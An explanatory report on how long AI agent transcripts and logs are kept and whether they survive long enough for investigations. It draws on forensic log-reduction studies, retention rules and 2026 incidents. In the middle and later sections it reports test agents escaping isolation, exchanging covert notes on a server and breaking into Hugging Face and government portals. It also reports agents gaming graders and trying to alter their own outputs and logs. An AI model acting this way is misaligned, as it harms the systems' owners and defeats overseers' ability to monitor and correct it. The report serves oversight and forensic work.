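The last reader, and the easiest to forget, is a client whose address the folder agent disclosed. She never gave the agent an instruction and can't open its interface. She needs to know that an agent acted and have an identifier to quote, perhaps printed at the bottom of the email. Her view of the log also has to last long enough for her to discover the mistake and complain.

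The firm must create these views before the transcript expires, because it can't recover a missing field afterward. The developer sees the most detail but for the shortest time, while an auditor who arrives a year later has only the saved fields. Those may be enough to decide whether a person approved an email, but they won't settle a dispute over what the agent said to get that approval.

### Who holds the full text

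In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including from organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which a provider doesn't store inputs and outputs by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A trigger that examines each request separately and then discards it would miss the pattern.

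Companies in regulated industries objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that Anthropic reversed the policy in September, after discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers. Under the replacement policy, the monitoring data stays in cloud storage the customer controls. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says eligible customers get zero data retention until the new system is ready. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement: automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk.

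These arrangements keep a buffer of full text but move it out of the provider's reach. That protects the customer's secrets, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer has to staff the queue of alerts. The customer also gains more control over the evidence. If the customer's own agent causes harm, an outside investigator may have to ask the customer for the records, and the customer may be able to destroy the key.

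### Runs that nobody flags in time

The combined scheme saves the full text of a run only if a person or program notices a problem before the text expires. Zhang and colleagues designed Hindsight for problems that software can detect and whose effects appear soon after their causes. A software trigger, like a tail-sampling rule, would miss an email sent successfully to the wrong client. In the earlier example, the supplier disclosed the hidden instructions in November. The file fingerprints in the index would identify the affected runs from March, but in April the firm would have deleted the text showing how the agent responded.

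If the disclosure had come within three weeks, the firm could have searched the index for the affected files and saved every matching run. It could also have written a new trigger and applied it to all the text still in the buffer. Under this scheme, nobody has to foresee a problem on the day of the run, as long as someone recognises it within 30 days.

A longer buffer gives people more time to notice problems, but keeping transcripts for 60 days instead of 30 would add 150 TB and double the amount of private text that a thief could take. How much it would help depends on how long people usually take to notice problems. Hindsight can instead record only half of all requests, which doubles the event horizon without using more memory. For agent logs, a firm could keep every transcript for 15 days and a random half for the next 30, which takes the same 150 TB as keeping everything for 30 days.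 A transcript would then have an even chance of being available 40 days after it was recorded, but it would have only the same chance on day 20, when the simpler policy would still have kept every transcript.

A small random sample of runs kept in full for two years helps with a different problem. If a run has a chance *f* of being flagged in time, and the firm keeps a random fraction *s* of the others, then

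chance that the text survives = f + (1 − f) × s

With *f* at 60% and *s* at 1%, the chance rises only from 60% to 60.4%, which barely helps a customer asking about one run. But reviewers can use the sample to estimate how much the triggers miss. If they read 1,000 unflagged runs chosen at random and find serious faults in five, roughly 0.5% of unflagged runs have such faults, or about 5,000 a day for this operator. OpenAI does something similar for one service, where it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review.

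A legal hold protects runs that are already in dispute. A lawyer or records manager defines its scope, such as every run that handled a particular client's files between two dates. The software finds those runs through the index and marks them, and the deletion program skips marked runs until someone lifts the hold. The program that destroys encryption keys has to check for the mark too, or the preserved text will be unreadable. The hold must also cover copies kept elsewhere, such as the mail gateway's log.

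A good index keeps a hold small. Holding 2,000 transcripts takes 10 GB. If a court instead ordered the operator to stop deleting any transcripts, and the order lasted 136 days, as the 2025 order against OpenAI did, the store would grow by 5 TB a day, or 680 TB in total, which is more than the whole schedule normally needs. If a client complains on day 45 about a run that nobody flagged or sampled, either kind of hold can save only the index entry and whatever other systems have kept.

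## Can anyone tell in advance which records will matter?

Keeping full text for 30 days works only if someone recognises an important run within that time, and a selection rule has to pick it out even sooner. Supporters of selection think trouble usually comes with a visible mark, such as an error, a rare sequence of steps or a risky permission, so sensible rules will lose little. Supporters of complete records expect the most important cases to lack these marks. They reason that someone will probably deal with a run that looks suspicious at the time, so the runs that lead to an inquiry months later are likely to have looked ordinary. Kenneally, writing about secure audit logs as evidence in legal disputes, compares logs with eyewitnesses. Nobody can plan to witness an event, and it is also difficult to foresee which digital transactions someone will need to reconstruct.

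One way to test these predictions is to take the complete log of a known attack, delete what a rule would have deleted, and repeat the investigation. Security researchers have done this with operating-system audit logs. Each entry records a program, the file or network connection it acted on, the kind of access and the time. An investigator links the entries into a graph, then traces backward from a symptom to find how the attacker got in, and forward to find what else the attacker affected.

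### Deleting entries and repeating the investigation

Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) based *LogGC* on the observation that much of what a computer does has no lasting effect. On a lab machine they monitored for six days, more than 94% of the files and other objects that programs used each day were gone by the end of that day. LogGC works backward through the log and keeps each entry that a running program or existing file depends on, directly or through other entries. It also keeps records of file deletions so that an investigator can trace damage, except for temporary files that only one program ever touched. It drops entries that a program's own log already covers.

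LogGC, with refinements such as splitting long-running programs into separate units of work, cut the logs of five users' machines to 7% of their entries on average, and those of a test auction site to under 3%. Lee and colleagues then traced eight attacks in both the full and the reduced logs. The reduced logs gave the same graph or a more precise one every time. In one case, the full log produced a graph of 16 items, most unrelated to the attack, while the reduced log produced a graph of five. But that improvement came from recording database changes in finer detail, not from deleting anything.

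Eight successes out of eight is encouraging, but a rule that failed in 31% of attacks would still pass eight in a row about 5% of the time, even if the researchers had drawn the attacks at random. The rule also removed every entry made by Xpdf, a PDF viewer, because displaying a document leaves nothing behind. Lee and colleagues assume that such activity won't matter to a later investigation. That is reasonable if the question is how a malicious program got onto a machine, but not if a firm wants to know who read a confidential report. In their test of information theft, an insider copied secrets into a web page, which still existed afterwards. If he had read them on screen and copied them onto paper, the reduced log would probably have held no trace of the theft.

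*High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes software that instead merges entries that repeat one another. If a program reads the same file twice, and nothing in between could have changed what passes from the file to the program, the second read adds nothing to a trace, so the software merges the two entries into one that covers both times. This let the same storage hold up to 3.4 times as much data, with no loss of accuracy in traces. A looser version, which treats a burst of similar events as a single operation, raised that to 5.6 times but introduced false links at a rate of 0.2%, compared with 13.9% for merging everything within the same window of time. With careful merging, an investigator loses the number of repeats and the exact time of each.

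Xu and colleagues rejected random sampling of entries because a trace follows a chain, and one false link can lead to hundreds of others. A firm that kept a random selection of the steps within an agent's run would have the same problem, which is a reason to sample whole runs instead.

Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, discarded more. Their rule keeps enough entries for a trace to reach the right programs and files, but not necessarily every route between them. In a simplified example, program B writes a file and then starts program A, which reads the file. A trace from A reaches B through the file, so the log can omit the entry showing that B started A. An investigator would still learn that B was involved, but perhaps not that it started A. The method cut the number of records by a factor of 4.6 to 19, and Hossain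 and colleagues report that files on disk shrank by a factor of 35 on average.

### How much evidence was left

Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, criticised the way these studies had tested their own rules. Each had chosen some attacks, set an analyst a particular question, and reported whether the thinned log could answer it. An analyst in a real inquiry might ask something else. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote their own versions of the earlier rules, carried out six attacks in a controlled setting, and measured

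evidence kept = attack events in the thinned log ÷ attack events in the full log

The count leaves out redundant events and those that also occur in a program's normal activity. Michael and colleagues also tested a rule of their own, LogApprox, which learns what kinds of file names each program ordinarily uses and merges the files that fit the pattern. It keeps every record of one program starting another and of every network connection. (*Node-Merge*, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), had already used templates for the files a program reads as it starts.)

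| Rule | Share of log removed | Attack evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, exact merging | 23% | 100% |
| Lee and colleagues, basic version | 38% | 96–99% |
| Michael and colleagues, LogApprox | 65% | 100% |
| Hossain and colleagues, two versions | 85% and 91% | 7–17% in the two worst cases, 85–94% in the best |

The comparison is rough because the middle column comes from a large set of logs and the last column comes from the six attacks. Michael and colleagues also had to rebuild the older rules from their published descriptions.

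A log that has lost 93% of the attack events can still lead an investigator to the right program, which is all that Hossain and colleagues designed their rule to ensure. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that whether the lost data matters probably depends on the case. Even a log with 99% of the events could lack the one that settles a dispute. The percentage of events kept therefore shows how much material remains for questions nobody has thought of yet, not how many of them an investigator could answer.

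These results partly match what supporters of selection predicted. Two of the rules kept all the evidence that distinguished the attacks from normal activity, but both removed less of the log than the two versions of Hossain and colleagues' rule, which lost the most evidence. A firm that only wants to save space may not need to discard anything. In 2021, Fei, Li and colleagues' *SEAL* compressed two real datasets by factors of 2.63 and 12.94 without changing the result of any query, and 89% of queries ran faster.

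### Why agent logs may be different

The operating-system logs in these studies record that a program wrote to a file, but not what it wrote. Xu and colleagues can therefore merge two consecutive writes without losing anything the log contained. If an agent saved two drafts of an email without reading anything in between, the same rule would merge the two saves, even if only the second draft contained a client's home address. The text an agent writes often determines whether its action was harmful.

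Routine reading is also more dangerous for an agent. In one of the six attacks, LogApprox merged the records of three software libraries the program had loaded beforehand. Michael and colleagues admit those files could have influenced the data sent to the attacker, but they accept the loss because the program loads them all the time. The folder agent also routinely opens project files, and any of them can contain hidden instructions. A rule that merged ten ordinary file reads under one pattern would remove the name of file seven from the log.

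Lee and colleagues' rule depends on splitting a long-running program into units that don't affect one another. This is hard with an agent, because the model usually receives the earlier history again at every step, and anything in it may influence the next action. If the email counts as a lasting effect, the rule has to keep all ten file reads that came before it. If the email doesn't count, because it leaves nothing on the firm's own machine, the rule could discard it and the reads together. Michael and colleagues similarly think LogGC may delete records of stolen data leaving a network, since the connections soon close.

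The questions differ too. The experiments were about how an attacker got in and what the attack affected, while people investigating an agent also ask why it acted and whether anyone had authorised it. An operating-system log does not record reasons, so the experiments could not test whether a thinned log preserves them. Even for ordinary security logs, Olegård and Axelsson (2024), in *When is logging sufficient?*, say that little is known about what they should contain to help an investigator, because researchers have mostly filtered existing logs instead of working out what to record.

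Agents are easier to log than desktop computers in one respect, because a run may have only a few dozen actions. Xu and colleagues found that an average desktop computer produced more than a million events a day. A firm can usually keep a short entry for every agent action, so it mainly has to choose which text to keep.

### What the signals looked like before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published in August traces the events back to April. (METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour separately.)

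| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent wrote a stray file to an internal server that supplied software packages | No response reported |
| May 12 | An agent left a note there, asking for a missing file | No response reported |
| Around May 26 | Agents were exchanging notes on the server and had reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
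| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders linked it to ExploitGym and the notes, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The server failed after heavy use by agents | Responders found that it had been compromised, took it offline and preserved its storage |
| July 7–8 | Cyber evaluations resumed, and agents began exchanging notes again | No response reported |
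| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't yet know |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alert | Responders began stopping the runs |
| July 20 | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI recognised the connection and told Hugging Face |

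In May, it would have been hard to justify keeping the first note as evidence. It read, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent that wrote it was in a training run and needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. Four days earlier, another agent had left a file on the server while working on a spreadsheet. Neither agent was taking a cybersecurity test, so a rule to keep more of the runs with dangerous-sounding tasks would probably have missed both runs.

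The report's timeline places the April file and the first note on the server before OpenAI rebuilt it on July 6. Responders had preserved the old server's storage on July 5, two weeks before anyone connected the agents with Hugging Face, so some of this history may have survived because of a decision made for another reason. If they had wiped that storage, OpenAI might have needed other logs to establish when the notes began.

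### What the stored reasoning revealed

After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the main model involved. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly the same, but more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

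This strongly supports keeping records that seem unremarkable at the time. Some of these agents got the right result by improper means, and training rewarded them for it. A rule that kept only failed runs would have discarded those records because the runs counted as successes. An index would have been little help unless someone had already thought of a label for the behaviour. OpenAI says that hindsight made it better at finding such cases, and it could find them only because it still had the text.

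The reasoning also showed intentions that the actions alone might not have shown. Models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to mislead the automated graders, and they said so very explicitly in their reasoning. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of their tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors see.

However, much of what OpenAI learned was how often a behaviour occurred. A small random sample of the runs could have shown that if the behaviour was common enough, but it would probably have missed the run in which an agent first left a note.

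The review also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. A firm could now treat this as a warning sign and keep every run on a task that no model has solved. But OpenAI found the pattern after the incident, so although it helps with the next incident of this kind, nobody could have used it to choose which records to keep from this one.

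### Signals that people saw

Better records would not have fixed what happened between May 26 and July 5. An internal team had seen the notes in May. On June 27 responders knew that agents were using the server to communicate, but the evaluation continued. After the outage, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the notes or understand their significance. Either the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, or they misjudged it. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

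This gives some support to keeping only selected records. An ordinary rule that saved every run connected with an alert would have kept evidence from June 27, two weeks before the break-in. That might have been enough to work out what the agents were doing and stop them. The saved runs probably would not have shown how the agents learned to behave that way, because that evidence was in training runs that had raised no alert.

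OpenAI also says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests software can recognise such behaviour as it happens. But the estimate is OpenAI's own, and the company expanded the system after learning what had gone wrong. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have written the right rule in April.

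It is also hard to read the April file as a warning because the report picks out the events that led to the intrusion and doesn't give the number of other stray files, odd notes or alerts that came to nothing. If there were thousands, the April file was no basis for stopping anything, however useful it became later. A record can be worth keeping even if nobody could have recognised its importance when the agent made it.

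### A replay test for agent logs

The forensic experiments suggest a way to compare retention policies for agents by testing them on agent logs. *Log Sanitization* (Lu and Miklau, 2008) earlier addressed the related problem of auditing changes to a database when policy limits what its owner may retain.

1. Take the complete logs from a known incident, together with ordinary runs from the same period.
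2. Have people who don't know the retention rules write the questions. These should include what the original investigators asked, and what customers, regulators or researchers might ask later.
3. Apply each rule day by day, using only the information that the firm had at the time.
4. Give each thinned log to investigators who don't know the answers.
5. Compare their answers with those that the full log supports.

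The main result would be

share of questions preserved = questions answered correctly from the thinned log ÷ questions answered correctly from the full log

Wrong answers should be counted separately, because missing log entries can lead an investigator to a confident mistake. For example, someone who finds no sign of a note before June might conclude that there wasn't one.

The table below is a rough version on paper, based on the dates in OpenAI's report. It assumes that someone asks four questions on July 20, and it covers only the agents' own logs, not the server's.

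| Question | Random 1% of runs | Only runs with an error or alert | Full text for 30 days, then an index |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did an agent first leave a file on the server? | 1% chance of having that run | Only if that run had an error or alert | Yes, if the index records such files |
| Why did an agent leave a note on May 12? | 1% chance of having that run | Only if that run had an error or alert | No, the text has expired |
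| Did cheating increase during training? | Probably, if it was common enough | Unlikely, because many of the runs counted as successes | Only for runs since June 20 |
| What did the agents do on July 11–13? | About 1% of the runs | Only for runs tied to an alert | Yes |

Investigators could answer all four questions from a complete archive if it included the agents' reasoning. If a 1% random sample were added to the 30-day scheme, they could probably answer all but the question about May 12. A real test would have to measure how often investigators ask questions of that kind and whether the answers change what they do.

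The result would depend on which incidents are used. In the work of Michael and colleagues, the most aggressive rules kept between 7% and 94% of the evidence, depending on the attack, so one incident is far too few to rank the policies. The test can also use only incidents that somebody noticed and for which a complete log survives. Noticed incidents probably have clearer signals, which would make selective rules look better than they are. Researchers could partly correct for this by planting, among ordinary runs, harmful ones that raise no error or alert, without telling the people who write the rules where they are.

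## How long passes before anyone asks for the records?

A record can answer a question only if it still exists when someone asks. The detection lag is the time between an event and that request, so a record is useful when

retention period > detection lag

Lags vary from case to case, while a firm usually sets one retention period for all its routine runs. It therefore needs to know how the lags are distributed:

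share of requests the log can answer = share of lags shorter than the retention period

If half of all requests came within 20 days and a tenth came after 200, keeping records for 30 days would cover at least half of the requests, but keeping them for six months would still miss at least a tenth. Firms rarely publish such figures, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed enough dates in 2026 to calculate the delay in several cases.

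### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of the company's internal training and evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, about 54 days later, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in.

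On September 18, 91 days after June 19, Services Australia's security staff were going through the agency's own logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. If the agency had kept logs for only 90 days, it would have deleted the June 19 entries the day before.

OpenAI's account of the break-in also changed. Its email said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials. The company apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays that statement at length, includes credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Anyone comparing the two accounts would have needed records more than three months old.

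On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

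The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic had identified all three by July 24, so the earliest went unidentified for between 85 and 114 days. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone looked. Once Anthropic started searching, it took about a day to find the incidents. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Only about one run in 23,500 was involved. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six involved, so the search depended on Anthropic having kept nearly every transcript for more than three months.

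OpenAI's review took longer. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, OpenAI found on September 29 that its agents had accessed non-public historical bushfire data through a New South Wales government website in June. That is a lag of 91 to 120 days, which the Guardian attributed to the volume of data OpenAI had to review.

The table compares these lags with three retention periods. It assumes that routine deletion carries on until the developer finds the event.

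| Event in 2026 | Time until the developer found it | 30 days | 90 days | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training agent reached an outside chatbot, September 20 | About 15 minutes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | 7–9 days | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal, June 18 | 54 days | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Earliest of Anthropic's incidents, April | 85–114 days | Lost | Kept only if it happened on or after April 25 | Kept |
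| First stray file in the Hugging Face case, April 20 | 91 days | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Access to New South Wales bushfire data, June | 91–120 days | Lost | Lost | Kept |

A 30-day retention period covers only two of the six rows. The Hugging Face case appears twice because the records that explain an incident can be much older than the incident itself.

The September case has by far the shortest lag because a monitoring system was already checking for that kind of behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a human reviewer began work three minutes after the alert, although the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then searched for similar cases and found other agents that had reached outside services by a similar route. Its monitoring had not flagged all of them with the expected severity, and in some cases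 an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking had been treated as a sign that it had never got out. Faster monitoring therefore shortens the lag for many incidents, but somebody still has to go back to the log to find the others.

All six events happened in training or evaluation, where developers have a stronger reason to keep long records than a firm with an office agent does. These records contain fewer customer documents, so keeping them does less harm to privacy, though the log of a break-in may include whatever the agent took. The lags may also be unusually long, because a training agent's work doesn't go to a client who could complain about it.

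### Stopping the clock

A firm can preserve the records of an incident it hasn't yet found if it suspends deletion before they expire. If a developer with a 90-day retention period had stopped all deletion on July 20, the day OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, the developer would have kept everything since April 21. The bushfire records from June would have survived until September 29, even though the developer didn't know they were there.

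With a 30-day period, the same order would have saved only records from June 20 onward. The Medicare break-in happened two days too early.

If a review lasts months, the firm therefore needs a hold on all the records it has not yet examined. The hold should begin when the firm first has reason to search, and it has to cover more than the runs already under suspicion. Keeping these records is expensive, as the earlier calculation for a million runs a day showed, but the firm can limit the hold to the kinds of run under review. Anthropic's review, for instance, covered only cybersecurity evaluations in which the model could have obtained internet access.

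Aviation has long had recordings overwritten before anyone stopped the recorder. A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation and other sounds on a loop, which for years has been two hours long as standard on US airliners. In a crash the recorder usually loses power, which preserves the last two hours, but after a safe landing it keeps recording over the oldest sound until somebody cuts its power.

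In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder overwrote the event because nobody pulled its circuit breaker in time. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew nearly landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where four airliners were waiting. The aircraft flew again and recorded over the approach before the airline's senior officials understood how serious the incident was. The captain told investigators he hadn't reported it until the following day because he was very tired and it was late.

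European rules have required 25-hour recorders on new large aircraft since 2021. The US Congress required them in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and set a 2030 deadline for fitting them to existing airliners, so many aircraft still fly with the shorter loop. A 25-hour loop suits aviation because crews must report serious incidents promptly. Nobody has a comparable duty to report most of what an agent does, and the lags in the table run to weeks and months. The recorders also offer a useful precedent on privacy, because US law bars accident investigators from publishing the audio but lets them release relevant parts of a transcript.

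### The incidents missing from the table

Known lags are biased towards short ones. A table compiled in December 2026 can include an incident from June only if it came to light within about six months. Any June incident that takes a year to surface will be missing, which makes a six-month retention period look better than it is.

More cases will probably appear. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to activity by its agents and had not finished its review. The organisations may not find the remaining cases themselves. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the Medicare break-in.

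Retention periods also distort the evidence used to choose them. Suppose half of a firm's incidents come to light within 60 days, half of those remaining within the next 60, and so on. The share that comes to light within *R* days is then

F(R) = 1 − 2^(−R/60)

| Retention period | Share of incidents whose records still exist |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% |
| 90 days | 65% |
| Six months | 88% |
| One year | 99% |

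Now suppose the firm keeps records for 30 days and discovers incidents only by searching them. It will miss 71% of its incidents. Every incident it does discover will have a lag of less than 30 days, and half will have a lag of less than 14, so its managers could reasonably conclude that 30 days is plenty.

Complaints from outside can correct this, because a client can complain whether or not the firm still has the log. The firm should record the date of the event behind every request, including requests it can't answer because the text has expired. After a year it would know roughly how the time between event and request varies. This data would omit incidents that nobody complained about, but keeping a small random sample of logs for longer could help with those.

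Security firms have years of data on ordinary network intrusions. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, says that in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2024, intruders had been inside the network for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. The median was 10 days when the victim found the intrusion, 26 days when an outsider warned the victim, and 5 days in extortion cases where the attacker announced the break-in.

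These medians are much shorter than most of the lags in the table, but they describe a different situation. An extortionist wants the victim to know about the attack, and many companies run software that looks for known kinds of intruder. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic were running on their developers' instructions, so the developers had less reason to treat their activity as an intrusion. A median also doesn't describe the slowest cases, which matter most to a retention policy. In the SolarWinds intrusion, customers of a network-management company began installing updates that contained malicious code in March 2020, and nobody discovered it until December. A firm with a six-month retention period would have deleted its records of the start of the attack by then.

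Lawsuits can take longer still. Some conversations in the ChatGPT sample that the New York court ordered OpenAI to disclose were more than three years old by January 2026. A firm that keeps logs mainly to defend legal claims should go by how long people have to sue, which is often several years, rather than by security incidents.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping some agents' logs, though it doesn't mention agents by name. Its logging duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk because of what they're used for, such as scoring credit applications, filtering CVs or deciding who gets healthcare benefits. The duties wouldn't normally apply to an agent that summarises a folder and emails the result to colleagues.

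According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't prescribe a format or a list of fields for most systems. Article 13 requires the provider to explain how deployers can collect and interpret the logs.

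Article 19 then requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. A company that builds a high-risk agent on somebody else's model can become the system's provider, so it can't assume that the model's developer will keep the necessary records.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

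The details of what to log are also unsettled. Two technical standards, prEN 18229-1 on logging and human oversight and ISO/IEC DIS 24970 on logging by AI systems, were still drafts in spring 2026, according to Help Net Security. Until they are final, a firm can't be sure whether six months of compact records will be enough or whether it also needs some of the text. The GDPR's limit on storing personal data still applies, so the six-month minimum doesn't allow a firm to keep every transcript indefinitely.

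Keeping records for six months would have covered every event in the table of 2026 cases. But the Act largely excludes research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market, so its minimum probably wouldn't have applied to those runs. The developers had the records because of their own policies.

After the SolarWinds intrusion, a 2021 memorandum, M-21-31, required US federal agencies to keep 12 months of searchable logs and a further 18 months in slower storage. The searchable logs alone would have reached back to the start of that attack. Under Vought's 2026 memo, which replaced the rule, a year of retrievable logs would also cover a nine-month lag, but an agency might have to bring the first three months back from slower storage.

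Some industries have much stricter rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule presumably covers an email that an agent sends to a brokerage client. It may not cover the agent's reasoning or the documents it read beforehand, which might be what the client wants to see in a dispute.

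### Whose copy lasts how long

When a firm runs an agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the firm and the model provider may both hold much of the same text. The provider receives each prompt and produces each reply. The firm can store both, along with approvals and entries from the mail gateway that the provider may never see. Each company sets its own retention period for its copy.

By default, OpenAI has kept API customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, or longer if the law requires it. Eligible customers can get zero data retention, although OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting. Zero data retention doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, including paid ones (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*).

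Anthropic's terms have changed twice since June. The June terms for its most capable models allowed Anthropic to keep prompts and replies beyond 30 days if they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offered the most capable models only to customers who chose a setting that allowed it to retain data and share it with the model's provider.

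The replacement announced in September, which leaves the records with the customer, entered public beta on November 23. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers using these models must still keep prompts and replies for 30 days, but can store them in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data from time to time for signs of an attack. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic get an alert, but Anthropic can't open the data.

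Anthropic chose 30 days to catch misuse spread over many requests, not to allow time for investigating complaints. Even for that purpose, the number is somewhat arbitrary. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic says it needs data for a "meaningful" period but doesn't argue that 30 days is the right one. The company also doesn't disclose how much traffic its scans cover at once, so it is hard to judge whether an attacker could avoid detection by spacing requests further apart.

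A customer can't use this 30-day store as its audit log. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the stored records can include prompts, replies and the model's reasoning, but they are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. The alerts are readable, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) says they contain neither prompts nor replies. On Anthropic's own platform, the system covers only requests made through the standard messaging interface. Uploaded files, batch job results and sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents aren't automatically covered, so a customer using those features has to check their terms separately.

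Suppose a client complains on day 45 that the folder agent sent her address to a stranger. If the deployer's model provider deletes its copy of the run after 30 days, that copy is gone unless someone flagged the run. With zero data retention, the provider never had a lasting copy. In either case, the deployer can answer her only from its own log and the mail gateway's, and only if both are kept for longer than 45 days.

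A deployer that has bought zero data retention for privacy may have less privacy than it thinks. The agreement covers only what the model provider stores, not the copies held by the deployer, its monitoring vendor or the recipients of the agent's email. Anthropic warns in its terms that the agreement may not cover outside websites either. If an agent includes a client's name in a web search, the sites that process the search may keep the name for as long as their policies allow.

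## Who reads the records, and how much can they read?

Even if the log still exists when a client complains, someone has to find the relevant part and read it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* divides debugging from an agent's records into three stages: capturing and storing the records, finding the failure and the step that caused it, and turning the diagnosis into a fix. Keeping records longer helps only with storing them.

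The raw record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, which takes a person five hours to read at 250 words a minute. An employee who did nothing else could read about 32 such records a month, so a firm whose agent made 2,000 long runs a month would need more than 60 such employees to read everything. Review capacity, meaning how much of the record people and automated reviewers can examine in a given time, is therefore usually far smaller than the log.

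### Whether more material worsens judgement

Information overload occurs when people receive more information than they can process in the time they have. Eppler and Mengis, who reviewed the management literature on the subject in 2004, describe the usual picture as an upside-down U, in which decisions improve as people get more information, up to a point, and then get worse.

The evidence for the downward part of the curve is mixed. In 1974 Jacoby, Speller and Kohn reported that people who got more information about more brands made poorer choices, judged by their own stated preferences. Russo replied the same year that picking the best brand by luck is harder with a dozen brands than with four. After allowing for this, he concluded from the same data that more information had helped. Jacoby later wrote that too much information can overwhelm shoppers, but that they usually stop looking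 before it does.

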